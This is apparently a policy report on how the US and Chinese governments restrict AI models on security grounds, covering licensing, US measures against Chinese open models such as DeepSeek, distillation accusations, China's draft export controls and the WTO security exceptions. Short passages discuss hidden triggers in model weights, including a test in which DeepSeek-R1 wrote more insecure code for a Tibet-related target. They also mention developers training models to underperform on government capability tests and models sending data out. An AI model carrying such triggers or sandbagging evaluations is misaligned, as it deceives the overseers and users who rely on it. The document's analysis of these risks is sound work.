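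### The encryption cases

The United States has tried to license the publication of software before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption programs as munitions. The engineer Philip Karn got permission to export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a floppy disk with the same code. He sued on free-speech grounds, and a trial judge ruled against him in 1996.

When Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley, he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that officials may not have almost unlimited discretion over who can publish it. In 2000, in a case brought by a law professor, Peter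 Junger, another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but added that national security can outweigh the protection.

These cases settled less than people often claim when they cite them as proof that code is speech and that governments can't control it. The court in Bernstein's case withdrew its ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. The Supreme Court never ruled on the matter.

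Weights are also harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program. A mathematician could learn his method by reading the source code. Researchers do study weights, but nobody reads half a trillion numbers to learn their author's ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. American courts generally expect a system that licenses speech to have definite standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. A private letter like Lutnick's, with no standard and no end date, would be very hard to defend if it stopped someone from publishing. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court rulings still leave the federal government a narrow path to regulating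 open-weight models.

### Early access for the government

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order meant to make such emergencies less likely. It calls for a framework under which developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft with a longer period, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

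According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency use classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Publishing the tests would show attackers which abilities the government fears most and let developers train their models to do badly on the tests. But secrecy may leave a developer unable to work out whether its next model is covered.

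The White House presents the order as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences while keeping its lead in AI. Early access gives officials a chance to find a dangerous ability, and repair government systems, before millions of people have that ability. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order states that it gives no authority to create a licensing or permit system, so on paper a developer can decline to take part without breaking the law.

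Critics say that it works as licensing anyway, and the events of June support them. Anthropic learned that Commerce could shut a model down in an evening, and got it back after promising officials more access. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the partial reprieve, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step". OpenAI had seen Fable shut down two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

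Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That seems an accurate description of the pressure on leading American developers, but a less accurate one of the law. An ordinary licensing authority publishes its criteria, has to decide by a deadline and gives reasons that an applicant can appeal against. In October the government had still not published the framework, so developers had much of the burden of a licence with few of its protections. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, had objected within a week of the order that it rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. The government can answer that rules take years to write, while models improve in months. That need for speed is a better explanation for the letter of 12 June than for keeping the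 framework secret into the autumn.

Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 since the framework was due, which suggests there is no complete ban. An ally without leading developers of its own still needs the US government to permit, or at least not object to, its seeing the most capable American models before their release.

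## What can governments do about open models made abroad?

The US government has much less control over GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built in Beijing and published for anyone to download. Export controls apply to whoever sends something out of a country, and nothing leaves the United States when an engineer in Chicago downloads a Chinese model.

Those controls can make Z.ai's next model harder to train by keeping chips from the company, but they do very little about the model it has already released. American users already have copies, and the exclusion for published technology would normally cover sending one to a friend in Toronto. A government that objects to a foreign open model therefore has to act on the people who use it, host it or do business with its developer.

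### Four worries that officials run together

The right measure depends on what the government is afraid of. Suppose an insurer in Ohio uses a Chinese model to handle claims.

The fear that customers' data will end up in China is justified if the insurer's staff type claims into the developer's own app, which sends them to the developer's servers. If the insurer runs the model on its own machines, the data stay in Ohio, and its engineers can ensure this by blocking the machines' outgoing connections.

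Any hidden behaviour in the weights, however, comes with the download. In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model normally wrote insecure code in 19% of cases, but in about 27% when told the program was for an industrial plant in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. The insurer can test for triggers it knows about, but not for every possible one. If it gives the model internet access, as many agents need, hidden behaviour could still lead the model to send data out.

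Running the model in Ohio reduces but doesn't end the insurer's dependence on its supplier, Z.ai. Z.ai can't take the copy back or raise its price. But the insurer will want next year's version, which Z.ai may charge for or not publish at all.

The insurer's exposure to misuse by third parties does not depend on which models it runs. If it banned every Chinese model from its offices, a criminal could still use GLM-5.3 to break into its systems. The same is true of a government that bans a model from its own computers.

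CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, draws a related distinction between AI that the Communist Party uses directly and the effects of Chinese models spreading around the world. It argues that the spread creates risks "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". That is true of misuse and accidental flaws, and in both cases other governments have no one in Beijing to bargain with.

### What other countries did about DeepSeek

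DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most popular apps in January 2025, and several governments acted within weeks. Some relied on data protection law and others on security grounds, with quite different results.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February on the privacy regulator's advice. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a Chinese cloud company without their consent. DeepSeek changed its practices, and the app returned in April. Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to pressure platforms instead, reporting the app to Apple and Google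 as illegal content in June.

Taiwan told its government agencies on 31 January not to use DeepSeek, citing security, and four days later Australia ordered DeepSeek's products, apps and web services off government systems and devices on the same grounds. Alongside South Korea's privacy case, the country's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

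The data protection orders protected the whole public, and DeepSeek could comply by changing how it handled data. The security bans protected only government systems, and DeepSeek could do little to get them lifted because it is a Chinese company. The Italian order didn't apply to an Italian company that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own server and sent no data to DeepSeek, though that company still had to obey the same privacy law.

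### The American tools

The United States has more tools than it has used. This is how they stood in late November 2026:

| Tool | Whom it binds | What it can't reach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and procurement bans | Government agencies and their suppliers | Private users | In force against DeepSeek; wider bans proposed |
| Entity List | Anyone sending US items to the listed company | Downloads from that company | In force against Z.ai; threatened against others |
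| Supply-chain rules | Potentially any American buyer or user | Copies that nobody can trace; users abroad | In force for other products; only drafts for open models |
| Sanctions | Americans dealing with the developer | Copies people already have | Threatened |
| Disclosure duties | American companies using the models | Companies that don't know what they use; criminals | Discussed |
| Duties on hosts | American hosting companies | Foreign hosts and people's own machines | Discussed, not adopted |
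| Official warnings | Nobody | Anyone who ignores them | Issued about distillation |

The clearest use of these powers is the Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and remove those they have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order, dated 24 July but not published until October, rests on a 2018 law about security in the federal supply chain. Agencies may ask for exceptions. The order doesn't cover national security systems because other officials have the power to issue orders for those.

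The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A contractor that retrained and renamed a DeepSeek model would be in breach, but the order could be enforced only if someone noticed. It is less clear whether the order covers an American model trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants to go further. His No Adversarial AI Act, which Congress has not passed, would keep all models from foreign adversaries out of federal systems, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

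The Entity List restricts what people may send to a company, and someone who downloads a model sends the company almost nothing. A listing makes it harder for a developer to get American chips and may frighten cautious customers away, but it doesn't make downloading the developer's models illegal. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, reflects a common misunderstanding when it says a listing would effectively block American access to a Chinese laboratory's technology.

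Supply-chain rules could reach much further. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from buying, installing or using technology from foreign adversaries if the risk is too high. In 2024 it used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. That ban worked partly because antivirus software is nearly useless without regular updates, which Kaspersky could no longer supply. A downloaded model works just as well without its maker's support, so Commerce would have to find the users to enforce a ban. The order also relies on the emergency powers law that exempts "informational materials", so a ban on model weights would probably be challenged in court.

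Commerce officials circulated draft supply-chain rules for Chinese open models, according to ChinaTechNews, but colleagues who feared the rules would harm innovation blocked them. A proposed executive order, which also was not adopted, would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromised them. Such a rule would affect the many businesses that rely on hosting companies because they don't own suitable hardware, but not people who run models at home. Running them at home is getting easier, and *China's AI Heist* points out that capable open models now run on laptops.

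By July the officials who opposed restrictions had lost ground, and the administration favoured gradually discouraging Chinese models rather than banning them. One of Axios' sources called this "slower and more durable". David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, objected that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". He has a point about their interests. Uren cites a source close to the administration who said these companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every three to five months.

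### The distillation accusations

Officials have mostly justified the threat of sanctions by accusing Chinese companies of theft, which is not one of the four worries. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Uren thought some designations seemed certain.

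On 8 September the National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI extended the accusation to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the six extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in millions of exchanges, and used middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get round American companies' ban on Chinese customers. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but don't say that it ordered them.

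There are good reasons to believe that a lot of distillation took place, but it is more doubtful that distillation was the main source of Kimi K3's performance. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that distillation could not explain away the model's performance, and Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate its effect. Ball's view deserves particular weight because his employer would benefit if everyone believed the opposite.

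Some of the agencies' details are also questionable. They accuse Moonshot of training K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But because of the June ban, Fable had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3. That was long enough to collect useful examples for the last stage of training, but K3 must have got most of its ability elsewhere. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, although neither came out until later that summer or autumn.

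The amount of distilled data also looks small. Moonshot reported training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. But this comparison understates the effect of distillation, because a small number of good examples late in training can greatly improve how a model reasons or uses tools. Distillation can therefore save months of work for a developer that was already competent without it.

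The disagreement matters for policy. If distillation is the core, American companies could hold back future Chinese models by guarding their services, which would help with misuse as well as competition. If Ball and Lambert are right, better safeguards would gain the United States a little time. The safeguards would not affect GLM-5.3 in either case.

The advisory is therefore addressed to American developers, not to the insurer in Ohio. It recommends that they look for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with one another, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. The last suggestion could harm legitimate customers. One warning sign is a new account that immediately uses as much as it can. A furniture maker's new invoice agent might fit that description, and the bookkeeper would then be checking answers that the developer had deliberately made worse.

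By mid-November, officials had not punished any Chinese company over distillation, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

### The House report of November 2026

The fullest official case against Chinese open models is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report published on 20 November by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. The chairmen opened their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also held classified briefings and closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics.

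They reached five findings:

- American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
- Price, easy customisation and performance near the frontier attract these businesses, and no American open model competes on all three.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, and American firms help by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.
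- China publishes models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and its developers have begun to charge.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss how they behave.

The evidence for the first two is good. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, though it counted any that cost at least $5,000 to run. The committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models, but downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy can serve many customers or none. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so they don't show how common such use is.

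Some of the companies' evidence is reassuring. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of data going to China. The committees don't seem to accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

The fourth finding depends on motive. The chairmen cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of creating lasting dependence. Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, gave a more commercial explanation in 2025, saying the company had to be open for people abroad to use its models. Both explanations are probably true, since a company with few foreign customers has good reason to give its product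 away at first, and a government that wants influence would want to help it.

### Is this another Huawei?

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think models could be worse, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

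A company can build on a foreign open model and release the result under a new name, without telling customers where it came from. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and its customers learned this only after an outside developer worked it out. A renamed model is therefore harder to identify than a Huawei antenna, which an inspector can find by climbing the mast.

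The comparison with network equipment is weaker on ease of replacement. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. That is much less disruptive than sending crews to thousands of masts. Network equipment also carries other people's calls and needs updates from its manufacturer for years, whereas a model on an isolated server needs nothing from China. The comparison fits Chinese models used through the developer's own service much better than it fits downloaded ones.

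The chairmen make twelve recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. These bans make sense for a control room, since a hidden trigger there could do great harm and nobody can rule one out. The chairmen also recommend an American programme for open models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. Such a list would have shown Cursor's customers that it used a Moonshot model.

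The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a similar rule, which would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in the Reuters report. Reuters could not tell whether the plan was gaining support. Airbnb replied that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses its few Chinese models through approved American hosts. China's embassy objected to politicising trade and technology.

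A disclosure duty would cost little and would help customers who care where a model comes from. But if companies had to disclose only the model's country of origin, Airbnb's notice would be the same whether guests' messages went to Hangzhou or stayed in Virginia. Guests could judge the risk to their data much better if the notice also gave the place where the model runs. Neither kind of notice would expose criminals who use these models, because they won't post one.

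Several of these measures would work better if businesses had a strong alternative to Chinese open models. The best American open model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese models, and Amazon's newer Ergo also trails Moonshot's best model. Until that changes, a company that gives up Chinese open models will often have to choose between a weaker model it can run itself and a closed model that its developer, or the Commerce Department, can switch off.

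## How does China limit AI on security grounds?

Chinese officials also worry about depending on AI that a foreign company or government can switch off. They keep foreign chatbots off the country's public internet and check Chinese ones before they open to the public. Since October 2026, they have required companies to register before taking certain AI technology abroad.

### A very broad idea of security

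In April 2014 Xi set out a "comprehensive national security concept" that covered eleven fields, including culture and ecology as well as territory and the armed forces. Official lists have since grown to about twenty fields, including AI and data. The National Security Law of 2015 defines security as the relative absence of threats to state power, sovereignty, territory, the people's welfare, sustainable economic and social development, and other major national interests. The law treats political security, which in practice means Communist Party rule, as fundamental.

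China defines national security so broadly that its officials can hardly overstretch the term at home. This also weakens their complaint that other countries overstretch it. If China counts economic development as part of its security, the United States can say the same about its lead in AI.

The companion principle is that development and security deserve equal weight. Webster traces it to Xi's 2014 statement that each depends on the other, and finds it in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The drafting of those rules suggests how officials apply the principle, which doesn't specify what to do when the two conflict. The first version, in April 2023, would have required AI output to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version, three months later, only required providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

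### Permission to open a service

Under China's 2023 rules, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator, the CAC. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include most chatbots, even one that helps the public with homework. The company tests its model and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own checks before the national office decides. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed the process.

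A 2024 technical standard sets out what the company must test. It lists 31 risks, starting with political ones such as inciting people to subvert state power, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses to discuss entire subjects, such as Chinese history.

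These tests mostly cover what a model says to the public. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into banks' computer systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites Webster making a similar point, that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability.

The 2023 rules also exempt companies that use AI without offering it to the public. The state therefore controls public AI services much more tightly than model weights. An engineer in Shenzhen can download GLM-5.3 and use it at work without filing anything, but has to go through the regulator before opening a chatbot built on it to the public.

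Foreign AI services face a higher barrier than domestic ones. China's internet filters block ChatGPT, and the 2023 rules let the CAC call for technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese law. Under the 2024 standard, companies that built on someone else's foundation model were supposed to use one that had been through the filing process, which in effect ruled out American models. But Beijing is only partly responsible for the absence of American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

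### Data leaving and chips arriving

China sorts data by how much harm a leak could do to the state. "Core data" concern national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests. "Important data" could endanger security, the economy or public health if they leaked. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it exports important data or the personal information of more than a million people in a year. For sensitive information, such as medical records, the threshold is 10,000 people. Most companies that export non-sensitive personal information about fewer than 100,000 people are exempt.

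Chinese officials have also discouraged some imports. In January 2026, when the United States began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had told agents the chips were not permitted, and that other officials had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large companies. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing published no ban.

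The policy's security rationale is that a country that relies on American chips can suddenly lose access to them. In July 2025 the CAC had also summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in an earlier chip, which Nvidia denied. But China is short of computing power. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power, and that matching one Nvidia chip took four from Huawei. Turning away H200s therefore delays Chinese developers' models now, in the hope that Huawei's chips will improve faster with more customers.

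### From private talks to a draft export list

The first news that Beijing might restrict foreign access to China's best AI models came from three unnamed people. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the commerce ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss the restrictions. Two of the sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models. Only one said officials had discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law and limiting who could fund AI start-ups. The companies and ministries did not comment.

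Beijing had already tightened its control over AI companies' foreign dealings. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in June it issued broad new rules on overseas deals.

China has long kept a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry officially proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).

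The draft would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Exporting AI that helps find software flaws would require a licence. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on core data and restrict exports of models trained on important data, whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). It would also restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

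For a restricted model, the effect depends on how it reaches people abroad. The table follows Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or the developer's online service | Not controlled |
| In a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not controlled |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
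| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| A foreign customer gets a copy to run locally | Ordinary licence |

Technology that is already public is exempt. The ministry says an automatic licence should come through almost as soon as the company applies.

The draft is much milder than the July report suggested. A bank in Nairobi could keep using a Chinese developer's online service and could download any model the developer published. The controls would apply if the bank wanted a private copy of an unpublished model. The draft therefore makes it easier for a developer to publish a model's weights for everyone than to give them privately to one bank. This makes more sense if the main aim is to stop foreigners from acquiring China's unpublished technology than if it is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

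The ministry's spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against vital infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI "always under human control", the phrase Xi had used in Shanghai. This reasoning fits the ban on malicious code, but it doesn't explain why the same announcement covers solar-panel factories. In the ministry's answers to reporters, the spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced. That sounds more like a policy for protecting a technological lead, although a dangerous tool does add less risk once everyone has something better. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who say the list must be updated to stop core technologies from leaving China.

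The exemption for published technology also leaves a large gap. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal coincided with the open release of GLM-5.3, a model very good at finding software flaws.

The public could comment until 15 November, and no final list appears to have followed by early December. But a registration requirement took effect at once and applies until the final list is in force. Companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. They have to state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

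On paper, registration only gives the ministry information. But Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this, according to ChinaTechNews. If the wording is accurate, registration already works somewhat like permission, much as American developers treat "voluntary" early access as something they can't refuse.

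### Why Beijing still allows open releases

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after registration had begun, so the new system has not ended open releases. Webster argued in August that Beijing gains a lot from these releases. They spread Chinese technology through workplaces around the world, create goodwill, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Start-ups get attention from investors and recruits. A company short of chips also struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets others supply the hardware. Open releases also undercut expensive American models, which pleases officials who resent American chip controls.

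Cheung and Wang add a security reason for releasing model weights. With the weights, a Chinese ministry or bank can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut off its access. This is a good reason for Chinese institutions to have the weights, but a developer could supply them privately instead of releasing them to everyone. Webster's commercial and diplomatic reasons explain the worldwide releases better.

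Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will close China's open models once dissidents start using them. Chinese platforms verify their users' identities and watch what they post, so a dissident with a powerful model would still struggle to reach many people without being traced. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could well change officials' minds, though evidently none had by August. A wave of break-ins at Chinese banks like the one in South Korea would seriously test their position, especially if investigators traced it to a Chinese open model.

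An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing a model's weights adds little to the threats China faces. The engineer reasoned that few people have the hardware to use the weights against China, and that the United States, which does, already has stronger models. But the engineer understates the risk, because criminals can rent the hardware cheaply.

Some Chinese legal scholars want firmer limits. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers of basic models should only have to file them, while frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay unpublished. Huang Li, another scholar, would forbid the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Her rule would probably have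 prevented the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The October draft also has tiers, but so far it encourages open release.

Chinese developers may close their models for commercial reasons, without an order from Beijing. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, points out that training frontier models is expensive and that companies need more revenue as the models grow. Once a developer publishes its weights, any hosting company can sell access to the model without having paid to train it. ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about income from the company's own service. But Schaefer also sees a reason to keep models open, a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology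 while there is no cheap, open American alternative.

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judge in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support also played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models, but warn that it isn't guaranteed to last. If officials tighten the rules, outsiders may find it hard to tell why. In July, Rebecca Arcesati considered it unclear whether talk of restrictions came from fear of AI that doesn't do what its makers intend or from fear of losing know-how. The October draft is better evidence of the fear of losing know-how.

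### Does China do at home what it opposes abroad?

Four days after publishing its own draft controls, China's commerce ministry condemned the American order that removed DeepSeek's products from federal agencies. A spokesperson called the order "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A fair objection would be that Chinese civil servants can't use ChatGPT at work either, and Chinese students can't legally use it at home.

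Chinese officials would probably reply that a country may regulate its own market but may not hold back another country's development. This distinction is reasonable, and it covers much of what China does with AI. The filing rules apply to Chinese companies as well as foreign ones, and they don't stop anyone in Kenya from using ChatGPT. If China turns down Nvidia's chips, that mainly hurts Nvidia and Chinese developers. American chip controls are meant to limit what Chinese companies can build, and they apply even to a data centre in Malaysia that has broken no Malaysian law.

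But the same distinction defeats the complaint about DeepSeek, because the order regulated the US government's own purchases and did not prevent DeepSeek from developing anything. The ministry's better argument is that the order discriminates by naming a Chinese company. China did the same to an American company in 2023, when the CAC barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. The CAC cited serious security problems but published no evidence. That year, Chinese authorities approved only Chinese processors for government computers.

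The reply fails more clearly where China's controls apply abroad. In October 2025 the commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need its licence to ship certain foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths to other countries. Geopolitechs notes that people called this China's version of the American rule that covers foreign products made with US technology. Officials would have decided case by case on applications to ship materials for the most advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. A month later, during a truce with Washington, China suspended the rule for a year.

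In an earlier measure, in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, specifically to the United States. MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) later suspended that ban until 27 November 2026. China can't justify either measure as regulation of its own market, since both could hold back another country's industry.

China's defenders say that the United States acted first. Cui, in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, notes that the rare-earth rule came ten days after the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on its restricted list. That sequence is correct, and retaliation may be an effective way to get a restriction lifted, but a control imposed in retaliation is hard to defend as a response to the danger of the goods themselves.

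An even clearer example came in August 2026, when China responded to new American restrictions on Chinese technology and imports with a package of countermeasures that included its first national-security investigation into foreign trade. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies export controls, reports that the investigation concerns printers and copiers. The security worry may be real, because such machines can leak secrets, but the ministry itself presented the package as retaliation. Xi asked other countries to oppose this use of security to justify measures that have another purpose.

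China is more consistent on AI itself, because its restrictions have so far done little to stop other countries from using or building AI. The October draft could change that if officials later made automatic licences harder to get. The ministry has already promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July. A country's relations with Beijing may therefore affect which models its banks can run privately.

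## When is an appeal to national security overstretched?

China and the United States can each accuse the other of overstretching national security, so the accusation is useful only if the same test applies whichever country took the measure. Trade law is a good place to look for one, because the United States, China, Russia and most other countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and have accepted the same security exceptions. These exceptions let a state depart from its trade obligations to protect its essential security interests.

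### What the treaties allow

Under the WTO's treaty on goods, the GATT, members promise among other things not to ban imports or exports and not to favour one member over another. Article XXI releases a state from these promises for any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action falls under one of three headings:

- it relates to nuclear materials;
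- it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
- the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A state may also withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security, and may carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter.

Article XIV bis of the GATS, the treaty on services, closely follows this model. Its military heading covers services that provision armed forces. The article also requires governments to tell other members as fully as they can about their security measures and about ending them.

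The words "which it considers" are difficult to interpret. If they apply to the whole clause, a state can escape any trade commitment by declaring a threat to its security.

### The Russian case

From 2014 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. By 2016 lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan had to detour through Belarus, and some goods could not cross at all. Ukraine complained to the WTO, and Russia replied that no panel could review a security measure. The United States, a third party to the dispute, also argued that the panel could not rule on it.

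In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel rejected the view that a state alone decides whether any of the three headings applies. It reasoned that the headings exist to limit a state's discretion, which they couldn't do if the decision were left to the state. A panel must therefore decide objectively whether there was a war or other emergency, and whether the state acted while it lasted. An emergency means something like armed conflict, a serious crisis that could lead to it, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels don't count. Russia met this condition easily, because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine.

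The panel then considered Russia's own judgement of its essential security interests. A state may generally define these interests for itself, but it must do so in good faith and can't simply relabel a trade interest. It must describe its security interests clearly enough to show that they are genuine, and the further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain. Russia had explained very little, but the panel called this "minimally satisfactory" because the fighting on Russia's border was so well known.

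The duty of good faith also applies to the link between the measure and the threat. Here the panel asked only whether Russia's restrictions were so remote from the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have imposed them for its security. The panel found that they were not, and Russia won. It let Russia judge whether the restrictions were necessary.

The plausibility test is easy to pass. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for a trade agreement with the European Union, but the panel considered this only part of the explanation. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions and questions whether Russia acted in good faith. The test can't settle that question, because the same border closure can serve both economic and security purposes.

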